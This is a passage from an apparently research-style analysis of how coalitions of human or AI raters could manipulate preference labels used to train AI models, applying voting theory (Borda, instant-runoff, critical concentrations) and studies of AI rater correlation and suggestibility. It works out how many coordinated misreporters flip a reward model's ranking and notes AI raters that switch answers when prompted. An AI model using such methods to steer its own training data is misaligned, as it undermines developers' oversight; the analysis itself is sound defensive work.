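The first and last rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), and the second from *SynthAVE* (2026). The three leading models were each right 91–93% of the time, but they tended to be wrong about the same things. At a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth fewer than two independent raters.

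Using models from different companies may not make raters much more independent. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same provider (0.40) and from different ones (0.42). Mixing strong and weak models worked better. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent raters to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose slightly, from 90.0% to 91.5%. The separate panel of three leading models was still more accurate, at 93.3%, although it was equivalent to only 1.4 independent raters.

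These studies measure whether models make the same errors on questions with a reference answer, so the correlation could be different on matters of taste. AI raters as a group may also differ from people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work finding that people are less sensitive to errors and favour responses that share their stance, while advanced models put more weight on correctness and harmlessness. Adding AI raters to a human pool could therefore add a bloc with its own shared preferences.

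AI raters also remove one of the main obstacles to manipulation, getting many people to follow a plan, because one operator who controls the prompt can give every copy of a model the same instruction. In part of Wu's study, models chose a response, then read a message saying that the other one was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate at which they switched was 91.4%. These were older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may be harder to sway, but a message that sways one copy of a model will probably sway the others.

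*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether AI raters would vote strategically on their own. It has 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, under plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant-runoff voting and Copeland. A model plays one voter, sees everyone else's ballots and submits its own. A program then checks every possible ballot to see whether any would have produced a better result, which is the case in half the elections.

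The paper reports no results for language models, but it does report that a voter who picks a valid ballot at random finds a profitable misreport in 22% of the elections that have one. A model would have to beat that figure to show any skill. The benchmark tests only single voters with full information and draws their preferences from Impartial Culture, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI raters collude in a real pipeline.

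### Uneven preferences and a changing list

Agreement above 50% already shows that some rankings are more common than others. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied how people's preferences are spread by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses and picked a favourite. For most prompts, the researchers wrote one response to reflect traditional values and another to reflect secular values, or one to stress security and another to stress self-expression. A third was balanced between the two.

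In every country, participants' average scores clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share fell clearly on each side. The evidence is limited because each score averages only a handful of choices, and even random picking would produce a cluster in the middle with some spread around it. The survey also recorded only favourites, not full rankings.

If people like a response less the further it is from their own position, then with three responses on a scale, nobody ranks the balanced one in the middle last. Only four of the six rankings can occur, and majority cycles are impossible. Impartial Culture gives the other two rankings a third of the total probability.

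The same paper shows that the list of responses favors some values over others. When 21 language models answered the prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four responses sampled from one model included a traditional one just 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. Raters can only vote for responses on the list, so whoever generates it can influence the result without voting.

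Near-copies can also change the winner. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. With only these two responses, A wins under the Borda count. If B′, a slightly worse copy of B, is added, the 60 raters rank A, B, B′ and the 40 rank B, B′, A. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and B′ gets 40, so B wins although no rater has changed their preference between A and B. Instant-runoff voting removes B′ and still elects A. A coalition that can add responses to the list may therefore be able to change the winner without misreporting.

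### Unstable answers and strategic ones

A rater can only misreport a preference that exists, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters' answers don't reflect one. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases in which the same person had scored very similar material more than once. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. That was true of 136 out of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

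Some of the PluriHarms prompts differed in meaning, so a gap between their ratings could be reasonable. Among prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one version of a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor and 0 to another. In PRISM, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

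They then classified 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt and response were identical:

| Classification | Cases | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | The rater had no real opinion but had to answer |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The rater formed a view on the spot, and it depended on what stood out |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The rater seems to have misread the task |
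| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | The rater had a real view that was still forming |

These are judgement calls about a small sample. The researchers picked the cases for being inconsistent, so the counts describe types of inconsistency, not how common each type is among all answers.

Inconsistency can also shift the overall result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher scores could be partly an effect of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

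Consistency checks can miss strategic answers. A coalition member has a settled preference but reports something else to change the result, and a disciplined member who is asked the same question twice gives the same false answer both times. Filtering out inconsistent raters can even help a coalition. If 100 of 1,000 raters are colluding and a check removes 300 honest ones, the coalition's share rises from 10% to about 14%.

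Unstable answers also make strategic misreporting more effective. Suppose A leads B by 2,000 Borda points in a pool of 10,000 raters. If 40% of them, spread evenly across the pool, answer at random, the expected lead falls to 1,200 points. If each member of a coalition can close the gap by one point, the coalition needs about 1,200 members to erase the lead instead of 2,000.

Wu's main experiment tested whether raters notice when someone changes their answer. Each of the 50 participants chose between two responses 20 times. Four of those times, Wu used the next page to present the rejected response as their choice and ask them to explain why they had chosen it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Some explained the choice by praising details that appeared only in the response they had rejected.

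This suggests that asking raters to confirm their answers is a weak safeguard against someone who tampers with stored labels, as the adversary in Xia's theorem does. However, the participants had no stake in the outcome and could not see the two responses side by side when they wrote their explanations. The result also doesn't show that the original choices were random, because the swap came afterwards.

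Wu then trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed at random. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the preferred response's average score lead for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required 33%. For comparison, reversing 25% of votes at random halves a lead in the raw count, for example from 60–40 to 55–45. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy, the usual measure, by only 0.9 percentage points.

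Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences left most of the signal intact, while reversing the 30% with the weakest preferences nearly destroyed it. This fits the election theory, in which close contests take the fewest misreporting voters to overturn. But the experiment doesn't directly test a coalition, because the reversed labels didn't push the model towards any particular result.

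### Whether Impartial Culture is a worst case

These departures would matter little if Impartial Culture were always the worst case, because a rule that resisted coalitions under it would resist them everywhere. The best-known proof of a worst-case result covers only majority cycles. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) proved that, with three candidates and raters drawn independently from a larger population, such cycles are most likely under Impartial Culture, at about 8.8%.

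The proof assumes that the number of raters tends to infinity and that the population's majority preferences don't form a cycle. The authors conjecture that the result also holds for more than three candidates. They don't discuss manipulation.

They also show that the result fails for pools of a fixed size. Their example works like this with specific numbers. In the population, 50.2% of people rank A, B, C, while 24.9% rank C, A, B and 24.9% rank B, C, A. A beats B easily, B beats C easily, and A narrowly beats C, so there is no cycle. But in a sample, C often beats A by chance, which creates one:

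| Raters in the sample | Chance of a cycle |
| --- | --- |
| 101 | About 48% |
| 10,001 | About 34% |
| 1,000,001 | About 0.003% |

Cycles are about four times as likely here as under Impartial Culture, even with 10,001 raters, which is a large pool for preference training.

Under instant-runoff voting, some rater populations are more vulnerable to coalitions than Impartial Culture implies. Take the earlier profile in which 43% of raters rank A, B, C, 32% rank B, A, C, and 25% rank C, B, A. B wins if everyone reports honestly, but some of A's supporters can elect A by listing C first. If 10,000 raters are drawn independently from a population with these proportions, a coalition can manipulate the resulting profile more than 99% of the time, and the chance tends to 100% as the pool grows. Under Impartial Culture, the limit for three responses is 16.9%.

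For coalitions of any size, Impartial Culture already gives a limit of 100% under plurality and the Borda count, so no other model can give a higher one. Calling Impartial Culture the worst case is therefore accurate for these two rules, but it adds no information. The label is misleading for instant-runoff voting, which looks safest under Impartial Culture, at 16.9%. A developer who picks instant-runoff voting because of that figure still has to check how raters' opinions actually divide.

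### Adding responses instead of raters

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) used a random-preference model in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* to prove that the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. If there is a cycle, no reward model can put every pair of responses in majority order, so they conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

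In this theorem, the number of responses grows, not the number of raters, and the result holds with as few as three raters. The paper uses *n* for responses and *m* for raters, the reverse of the notation here, so the result is easy to misread.

Under Impartial Culture, longer lists of responses are more likely to contain a cycle. If the responses are divided into groups of three, raters' rankings within one group are independent of their rankings within another, so in a large pool each group has a separate 8.8% chance of a cycle. With 30 responses there are ten groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − 0.912¹⁰, or about 60%. With 300 responses it is above 99.9%.

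Liu and colleagues say Impartial Culture is often unrealistic, and they extend the theorem to the Luce model, which allows some responses to be more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight. A rater fills the ranking from the top, picking each response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. Equal weights give Impartial Culture. The theorem still holds if all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits as the list grows. Rankings no longer have to be equally likely, but raters are still independent, so the model has no blocs.

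Adding raters has the opposite effect if the list is fixed and the weights differ. Suppose three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1. A rater prefers the first to the second with probability 3/5, the second to the third with probability 2/3, and the first to the third with probability 3/4. In a large pool, the majority almost certainly prefers the higher-weighted response in every pair, so there is no cycle.

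The paper also shows that, under the same conditions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists tends to zero as responses are added. With an odd number of raters and no Condorcet winner, a majority always prefers some other response to the winner. If everyone in that majority ranks this other response first, it wins under plurality, instant-runoff voting or any other rule that elects a majority's shared first choice. The manipulability rate of all these rules therefore tends to 100% as the number of responses grows, even if some responses are more popular than others.

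The list may have to be extremely long before this happens. Suppose there are 101 raters and one response has nine times the weight of each of its rivals, so each rater prefers it to any given rival with probability 90%. The chance that a majority prefers a given rival is about one in 10²⁴. Even with a million responses on the list, the response with the greater weight would almost certainly be the Condorcet winner.

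## Recomputing resistance when raters share a leaning or form blocs

When many raters share one ranking, their favourite response has a lead that grows in proportion to the pool. If the shared leaning is strong enough, no coalition can overturn that lead, and adding raters makes the result safer. The strength required depends on the voting rule. The Borda count, which ordinary reward-model training resembles, needs one of the strongest leanings. A pool divided into blocs can behave differently, even if its raters agree most of the time.

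### One shared ranking and random raters

Perturbed Culture is a simple model of a shared leaning. Each rater independently holds the same reference ranking with probability θ, the concentration, and a uniformly random ranking otherwise. A concentration of 0 gives Impartial Culture, and 1 gives unanimity. Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced the model in 1967 to study majority cycles. Cycles remain fairly common under Impartial Culture however large the pool, but if θ is above zero, their probability approaches zero as raters are added.

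Suppose the reference ranking is A, B, C, D and θ is 0.3. In a pool of 10,000 raters, about 3,000 hold the reference ranking and 7,000 have random rankings. The random raters split evenly on every pair, so each response beats those below it in the reference ranking by 6,500 to 3,500. In general, θ equals the majority's share on a pair minus the minority's share.

This gives a rough way to estimate θ from agreement rates. The human agreement rates of 56%, 63% and nearly 80% in the previous section would correspond to θ values of about 0.35, 0.5 and nearly 0.8. The conversion assumes that opinion divides equally on every pair, which is rarely true of real pools.

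Raters can agree on the reference ranking without having thought about it. If 30% of raters copy their answers from the same AI model and everyone else answers at random, θ is also 0.3. A rule that resists coalitions at that concentration then protects the option the AI model ranked first.

### The critical concentration

Under plurality with *m* responses, all the raters who hold the reference ranking put its top response, A, first, and so do one in *m* of the random raters. A's share of first places is therefore θ + (1 − θ)/*m*.

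A coalition for B can include only raters who prefer B to A. Nobody with the reference ranking does, so the coalition contains at most half of the random raters, a share of (1 − θ)/2. It can elect B if

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/*m*

Multiplying both sides by 2*m* and collecting the terms in θ gives

θ < (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2)

This is plurality's critical concentration. With four responses it is 2/10, or 0.2. Durand's 2025 paper proves that, as raters are added, the manipulability rate tends to 1 below this concentration and to 0 above it. The change is sharp because random variation in the two shares shrinks as the pool grows, until even a small difference between them determines whether manipulation is possible.

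The table gives the approximate chance, with four responses, that the raters who prefer B to A outnumber those who list A first:

| Concentration | 100 raters | 1,000 raters | 10,000 raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 74% | 99% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.20 | 48% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 1% | Under 0.01% |

Adding raters therefore makes manipulation more likely in the first row and less likely in the last. Durand also proved that the manipulability rate approaches its limit exponentially fast on both sides of the critical concentration θ*c*. The gap between the rate and its limit is at most of order e^(−*c*(θ − θ*c*)²*n*), where *c* is a positive constant that depends on the rule and the number of responses.

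Under this bound, halving a pool's distance from the threshold quadruples the number of raters needed for the same assurance. In simulations of plurality with four responses, Durand found that pools far from the threshold followed this pattern, but for pools close to it, halving the distance required only about 2.4 times as many raters. In the simulations, the rate exactly at the threshold appears to settle somewhere between 0 and 1, but nobody has proved this.

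### Why the Borda count needs a stronger leaning

Under the Borda count, a coalition for B can do more than raise B. Its members can also move A to last place. For the outcome between A and B, the pool then consists of three groups:

| Group | Share of the pool | Points by which each rater puts A ahead of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters with the reference ranking | θ | 1 |
| Random raters who prefer A to B | (1 − θ)/2 | (*m* + 1)/3 on average |
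| Coalition members | (1 − θ)/2 | −(*m* − 1) |

The figure for the second group is the average distance between two places picked at random from a ranking of *m* responses. With four responses, three of the six possible pairs of places are one apart, two are two apart and one is three apart, so the average is 10/6, or 5/3.

B overtakes A if the coalition's points outweigh those of the other two groups:

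(1 − θ)/2 × (*m* − 1) > θ + (1 − θ)/2 × (*m* + 1)/3

Moving the last term to the left leaves (1 − θ)(*m* − 2)/3 > θ, which simplifies to

θ < (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1)

The coalition must also stop C or D from overtaking B. In the 2026 paper, Durand shows that below the threshold the coalition can always do this by choosing the order of the responses between B and A. At a concentration of 0.3 with four responses, for example, about 93% of the coalition would submit B, D, C, A and the rest B, C, D, A. Most would put D above C because the raters with the reference ranking have given C more points.

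The Borda threshold is 0.25 with three responses, 0.4 with four and 0.73 with ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Each extra response lets coalition members rank A one place lower, while a rater with the reference ranking still puts A only one point ahead of B. Plurality's threshold never exceeds one third, because a coalition cannot take first places away from A.

### Thresholds for the main rules

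Durand calculated the critical concentration for every standard rule based on rankings. Here are the main ones:

| Rule | Formula | 4 responses | 10 responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with Runoff | (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3) | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Maximin | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Kemeny | (*m* − 2)/(4*m* − 5) | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Plurality | (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
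| Copeland | 1/4 for five or more responses | 0 to 0.25, depending on tie-breaking | 0.25 |
| Black | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coombs | (*m* − 1)/(3*m* − 1) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bucklin | (*m* − 2)/(2*m* − 2) | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Borda count | (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Kim–Roush | (*m* − 2)/*m* | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Coombs repeatedly removes the response that the most raters rank last. Bucklin counts first-place rankings, then adds second-place rankings, then third, until some response has a majority.

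An example shows why Maximin, Kemeny and Copeland differ. Suppose θ is 0.2 and 10,000 raters rank four responses. All 4,000 raters who prefer B to A put B first and A last. A still beats B by 6,000 to 4,000, but now loses to C and D by 5,333 to 4,667 each.

- Maximin compares worst results. A's worst result is 4,667 votes and B's is 4,000, so A still wins.
- Kemeny weighs the size of each majority. Putting A first contradicts two majorities of 667 each, a total of 1,333. Putting B first and A last contradicts A's majority of 2,000 over B, so A still wins. With ten responses, A would lose to eight others by 667 each, a total of 5,333, and B would win.
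- Copeland counts only wins. A has one and B has two, so A loses.

Whether B then wins under Copeland depends on the contest between C and D. With an odd number of raters, either C or D must beat the other. The winner of that pair also has two wins, so the tie-breaking rule decides between it and B. With an even number, the coalition can divide its ballots so that C and D tie, which leaves B alone in first place. As under Impartial Culture, this difference between odd and even pools disappears with five or more responses.

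Tie-breaking doesn't matter above a concentration of 1/4. More than half the raters then rank A above both of any two rivals, so A still beats every other response after the coalition misreports, and any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner still elects A. Durand calls such a response a Resistant Condorcet Winner, and a developer can check for one in real rankings without assuming Perturbed Culture.

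Veto has a threshold of 1 because the shared ranking adds votes only against D, the last response. A, B and C therefore get fewer votes against them than average, and a coalition for any such response can usually succeed. With three responses, even a slight shared leaning raises Veto's limit rate from about half to 100%.

Instant-runoff voting has a threshold of zero. Among any *k* responses including A, A's share of first places is θ + (1 − θ)/*k*, which is above the average of 1/*k* for any positive θ. In a large enough pool, A is therefore a Super Condorcet Winner, and no coalition can defeat it under this rule.

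A weak leaning may have this effect only in a very large pool. If θ is 0.01 in a pool of 10,000, A leads B by 100 votes on average, but random variation in that lead is also about 100 votes. A therefore has only an 84% chance of beating B, and the pool still behaves much like Impartial Culture, the case of zero concentration, where de Panafieu and colleagues put the limit rate with four responses at 34.7%. The average lead grows in proportion to θ*n* and its random variation in proportion to √*n*, so the pool must have many more than 1/θ² raters before the threshold result is a good guide.

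### Four responses at a concentration of 0.3

At θ = 0.3, the Borda count is below its threshold of 0.4, while plurality, Maximin and instant-runoff voting are above theirs. With 10,000 raters, 3,500 prefer B to A. Here is what happens if all of them work for B:

| Rule | A's position | Best the coalition can do for B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 4,750 first places | 3,500 first places | A wins |
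| Maximin | At least 5,333 votes in every comparison | 3,500 votes against A | A wins |
| Instant-runoff voting | At least 4,750 first places among four, 5,333 among three and 6,500 among two | Cannot bring A below the average in any round | A wins |
| Borda count | 17,167 points | 18,833 points | B wins |

With honest ballots, A would have 19,500 Borda points and B 16,500. About 1,750 of the coalition's 3,500 members honestly rank B immediately above A, and each of them can take two points off A's lead by putting B first and A last. So 1,501 of them, or 15% of the pool, are enough to elect B.

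With ten responses, each such rater can shift the gap by eight points. A's honest lead is still about 3,000 points, so only 376 raters, less than 4% of the pool, can overturn it.

The Borda count still protects well against small coalitions when raters share a leaning. Under Impartial Culture, the average coalition needed was 47 raters with four responses and 20 with ten. At a concentration of 0.3, it was 1,501 and 376, and it grows in proportion to the size of the pool rather than to its square root. A group of 50 friends would be too small to change the result here, even though the profile is manipulable.

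A shared leaning also reverses the order of plurality and the Borda count. Under Impartial Culture, plurality is easier to manipulate at every coalition size. With a shared leaning of strength θ, A leads B by about θ*n* under both rules, but each defector gives B one more vote under plurality and up to *m* − 2 more points under the Borda count. At θ = 0.1, where a coalition can manipulate either rule, electing B among four responses takes 1,001 of 10,000 raters under plurality and 501 under the Borda count.

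### From elections to reward models

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled labels ranks responses roughly by Borda count, while fitting it to majority labels produces a Copeland ranking. If those correspondences hold, majority labels resist coordinated misreporting better by these thresholds. With four responses at θ = 0.3, a large enough coalition can put B first if developers pool the labels, but not if they record only each pair's majority. With ten responses, protecting a pooled result requires more than about 86% of raters to agree on each pair, compared with 62.5% for a majority-label result.

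With pooled labels and four responses at θ = 0.3, A's fitted score is about 0.3 higher than B's when raters are honest. If all 3,500 raters who prefer B misreport, B leads by about 0.17. Under majority labels, A keeps all three of its wins, but the coalition can still flip the label between C and D because only 4,750 of the 10,000 raters are outsiders who prefer C. Majority labels can therefore protect the top response without protecting the rest of the ranking, which also affects training.

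Applying these thresholds to reward models is an inference, because Durand's theorems concern elections in which everyone ranks the same list, and nobody has tested them on a preference-training pipeline. The comparison also depends on the conditions given earlier for matching each kind of label to a voting rule. In particular, majority labels offer no extra protection if only one rater judges each pair.

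### Tests on film ratings and elections

Durand tested the predicted order of the rules on two collections of real preferences. In the Netflix collection, the candidates are films and the voters are the users who rated them. It has 2,243 original profiles, each with 3 to 11 films and 1,000 to 91,880 users. The FairVote collection has 162 political elections, each with 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters.

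Many Netflix users gave several films the same rating, and many FairVote voters ranked only some candidates. Durand used random noise to turn these into complete rankings, making five versions of each Netflix profile and 62 of each election, for totals of 11,215 and 10,044 profiles. The election profiles all come from 162 elections, so they are narrower evidence than 10,044 separate elections would be.

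For each profile and rule, a program searched for a coalition that could change the winner. Durand didn't fit θ to the data. If profiles vary in how strongly voters lean towards one ranking, a rule with a higher threshold should be manipulable in more of them, so the thresholds predict the order of the rules' manipulability rates but not the rates themselves.

With five candidates, the predicted order closely matched the observed order in both collections. Rules with the same threshold also had similar rates. Maximin and three other rules with a threshold of 1/7 differed by less than half a percentage point. Plurality with Runoff should become more manipulable than Maximin above nine candidates, but in the Netflix data this happened at seven or eight.

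Instant-runoff voting did best by a wide margin. Durand's 2025 paper reports that no coalition could manipulate it in 95.9% of Netflix profiles and 96.3% of FairVote profiles. A Super Condorcet Winner existed in 94.1% and 96.2% of these profiles, respectively, which accounts for nearly all of this resistance. Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents* describes an earlier analysis of the Netflix data, in which instant-runoff voting and similar rules were vulnerable in under 5% of elections, compared with over 40% for the two-round system, over 80% for plurality and close to 100% for some other rules.

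A Condorcet winner existed in 99.3% of Netflix profiles and 99.98% of FairVote profiles, so in this respect both collections also look much more like Perturbed Culture than Impartial Culture.

The model made some wrong predictions:

- Coombs was more manipulable than predicted at every number of candidates.
- Bucklin was more manipulable than predicted with three candidates and less with longer lists.
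- Veto and Kim–Roush had almost identical rates, although their thresholds differ. With few candidates, both were less manipulable than the model implies.

Durand attributes these errors to how the model treats lower places. A popular candidate should get few last places, but under Perturbed Culture, candidate A gets as many as B or C, and only D gets more. This distorts predictions for rules that count last places. Bucklin has a similar problem with second places, because everyone with the reference ranking puts B second.

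These tests support using the thresholds to compare rules, but not to estimate the risk for a particular pool. Manipulability was much lower in the FairVote data than in the Netflix data, although the rules ranked in nearly the same order. Film ratings and political ballots may also divide people differently than comparisons of AI responses do.

### What one shared ranking cannot represent

Perturbed Culture assumes that there is one popular ranking and that everyone who doesn't hold it answers at random, so it can't represent a second organised group. Suppose that 55 of 100 raters rank A, B, C and the other 45 rank B, A, C. Under the Borda count, A wins by 155 points to 145. If 11 of the 45 move A to last place, A falls to 144 and B wins.

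With 10,000 raters divided in the same way, A leads by 1,000 points and B's supporters need 1,001 defectors. That is about ten times √*n*, the scale at which Mossel and colleagues found that coalitions become powerful when every response has a real chance of winning. It is also less than a quarter of B's bloc of 4,500 raters, who already want the same result.

An average agreement rate would not reveal this danger. Two raters drawn from the pool agree about half the time on whether A is better than B, but always agree that both are better than C. Their average agreement across the three pairs is 83.5%, which would imply a concentration of about 0.8 under Perturbed Culture. That is far above the Borda threshold of 0.25 for three responses, so the model would wrongly classify the pool as safe.

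Longer lists make the problem worse. Suppose everyone puts A and B in the top two places, a minority prefers B, and the rest of the ranking is the same for all. If the minority's share is *b*, A's honest lead is (1 − 2*b*)*n* points. Each member of the minority can reduce it by *m* − 2 points by moving A to last place. The minority can therefore elect B if

*b*(*m* − 2) > 1 − 2*b*, or *b* > 1/*m*

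The bloc needs more than a third of the pool when there are three responses, but just over 10% when there are ten, even though nearly 90% of raters then prefer A. This assumes that A's supporters keep reporting honestly.

In the 55–45 pool, A wins under instant-runoff voting and plurality no matter how the other 45 raters vote, because 55 raters rank it first. The same holds under Copeland and Maximin, because those 55 raters rank A above both B and C.

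Instant-runoff voting can still fail when no response has a majority of first places. Nokia gives an example in which 45 voters rank A, B, C, 40 rank B, C, A, and 15 rank C, A, B. The rule removes C, and A wins. But B's supporters prefer C to A. If 13 of them list C first, B has 27 first places and C has 28, so the rule removes B instead and C beats A by 55 to 45. In a pool of 10,000 split in the same proportions, changing the winner this way takes 1,251 raters.

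Instant-runoff voting may also lose its advantage when opinion divides along a single scale, such as from cautious to permissive answers. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compared 22 voting systems and found that instant-runoff voting and its variants were generally the most resistant, but did not seem to be for preferences of this kind. In the earlier pool divided 43–32–25, some of A's supporters can get the compromise response B removed early, which fits this pattern.

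### Urn models

Urn models allow several rankings to become popular at once. *Paradox of voting under an urn model* (Berg, 1985) uses one to study majority cycles. The urn starts with one ball for each possible ranking. Each rater in turn draws a ball, adopts its ranking, and returns it with α extra balls of the same kind. Popular rankings therefore tend to become more popular, but chance determines which ones.

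With three responses to rank, the second rater in effect copies the first with probability α/(6 + α). This probability is 0 when α is 0 (Impartial Culture), 1/7 when α is 1 (Impartial Anonymous Culture), and 1/2 when α is 6. At that last value, two raters hold the same ranking about 58% of the time, and a large pool will often consist mainly of a few blocs.

Lepelley and Valognes (2003), in *Voting Rules, Manipulability and Social Homogeneity*, compared eight voting rules for choosing among three responses while varying how similar raters' preferences were. The ranking of the rules by manipulability could change considerably with the degree of similarity, but instant-runoff voting, which they call the Hare method, was the least manipulable at every level of similarity.

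This extends the case for instant-runoff voting beyond pools with a single shared ranking, at least for lists of three. However, the result is an average over many possible pools, including the 43–32–25 pool. A developer who knows how a pool divides into blocs should calculate what each bloc could do under the chosen rule, because even the rule with the lowest average rate may be manipulable in that pool.

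## Applying the results to people who draft a constitution

Some developers ask members of the public what principles a model should follow, and these people can misreport their preferences too. Most of the theorems so far concern raters who rank a list of responses to elect one, but people drafting a constitution usually approve or reject many statements, and several can pass.

If each statement needs a fixed number of approvals, and raters judge each one on its own merits, no rater acting alone can gain by misreporting, whatever the size of the pool. Groups can still gain by trading votes. Adding raters doesn't prevent this if the groups grow with the pool.

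### Two public exercises

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies how the public can shape AI, asked American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography, and all were somewhat familiar with generative AI. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own.

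Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Those statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, so the relevant *n* for a single statement was much smaller than 1,002.

The organisers scored each statement by its support across opinion groups, then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. After they merged similar statements, the public constitution had 75 principles, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

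Anthropic used the public constitution to train a research model, not a deployed one. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own constitution and did about equally well on language and mathematics tests. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's announcement of the exercise, says that Claude itself relied on a constitution curated by employees. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also came from inside the company, with feedback from external reviewers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses the public principles as a standard for comparing models.

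OpenAI's exercise had more influence on deployed models but gave participants no vote on the rules. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four responses to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

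Reviewers adopted some of the proposed changes to OpenAI's Model Spec, and OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a broad group of staff from across OpenAI approves final updates. Nobody can calculate a manipulability rate for this process, because no fixed rule turns the rankings into a decision. One of OpenAI's methods kept the proposals that most improved agreement with participants' rankings of responses. A coalition could therefore coordinate its rankings to make a change look more popular than it was, although the reviewers could then reject the change.

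### Why results about rankings carry over poorly

One way to apply the earlier theorems is to treat each possible constitution as one response. With 275 statements, there are 2²⁷⁵, or about 6 × 10⁸², possible constitutions. The large-pool theorems hold the number of responses fixed while raters are added, but here the responses vastly outnumber the raters.

Dey and Narahari (2013), in *Asymptotic collusion-proofness of voting rules*, studied this reversed case by fixing the number of raters and letting the list grow without limit. They asked whether newcomers who join the vote could gain by misreporting. Under Impartial Culture, the share of profiles safe from two or more newcomers does not approach 100% for plurality, Veto or the Borda count as the list grows.

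If 1,000 raters in a plurality vote each pick a favourite at random from a million responses, there is about a 61% chance that no two of them pick the same one. Every response with any votes then has exactly one. Two more raters with different favourites can agree on a compromise and elect it with two votes.

Dey and Narahari proved that, under the Borda count, the share of profiles vulnerable to a single newcomer tends to 100% as the list of responses grows. On a long enough list, some pair of responses will almost certainly be near the top of every ballot, with scores close together. With *m* responses, one ballot can shift the gap between two of them by up to *m* − 1 points, which is then enough to decide between that pair. However, Dey and Narahari count a profile as vulnerable if a newcomer with *some* set of preferences could gain, even if the actual newcomer has different preferences.

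These results, like the rising limits for instant-runoff voting, are a reason not to ask a panel to pick one constitution from a huge list. They apply less to approving statements one at a time, partly because Impartial Culture makes little sense for constitutions. A rater who wants a statement telling the model to admit uncertainty will usually want it whatever else the constitution contains. A rater's preferences are separable if, in the rater's view, each statement either improves every constitution it is added to or worsens every one. With three statements there are eight possible constitutions and 40,320 ways to rank them. Only 384 of those rankings are separable, so under Impartial Culture a rater would have less than a 1% chance of having separable preferences.

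### A fixed quota for each statement

Suppose each statement passes if at least a set number of raters approve it. A rater with separable preferences then has no reason to lie, even with full knowledge of the other ballots. A vote on one statement can affect only whether that statement passes. If the other raters have already settled the result, the vote has no effect, and otherwise an honest vote produces the result the rater wants.

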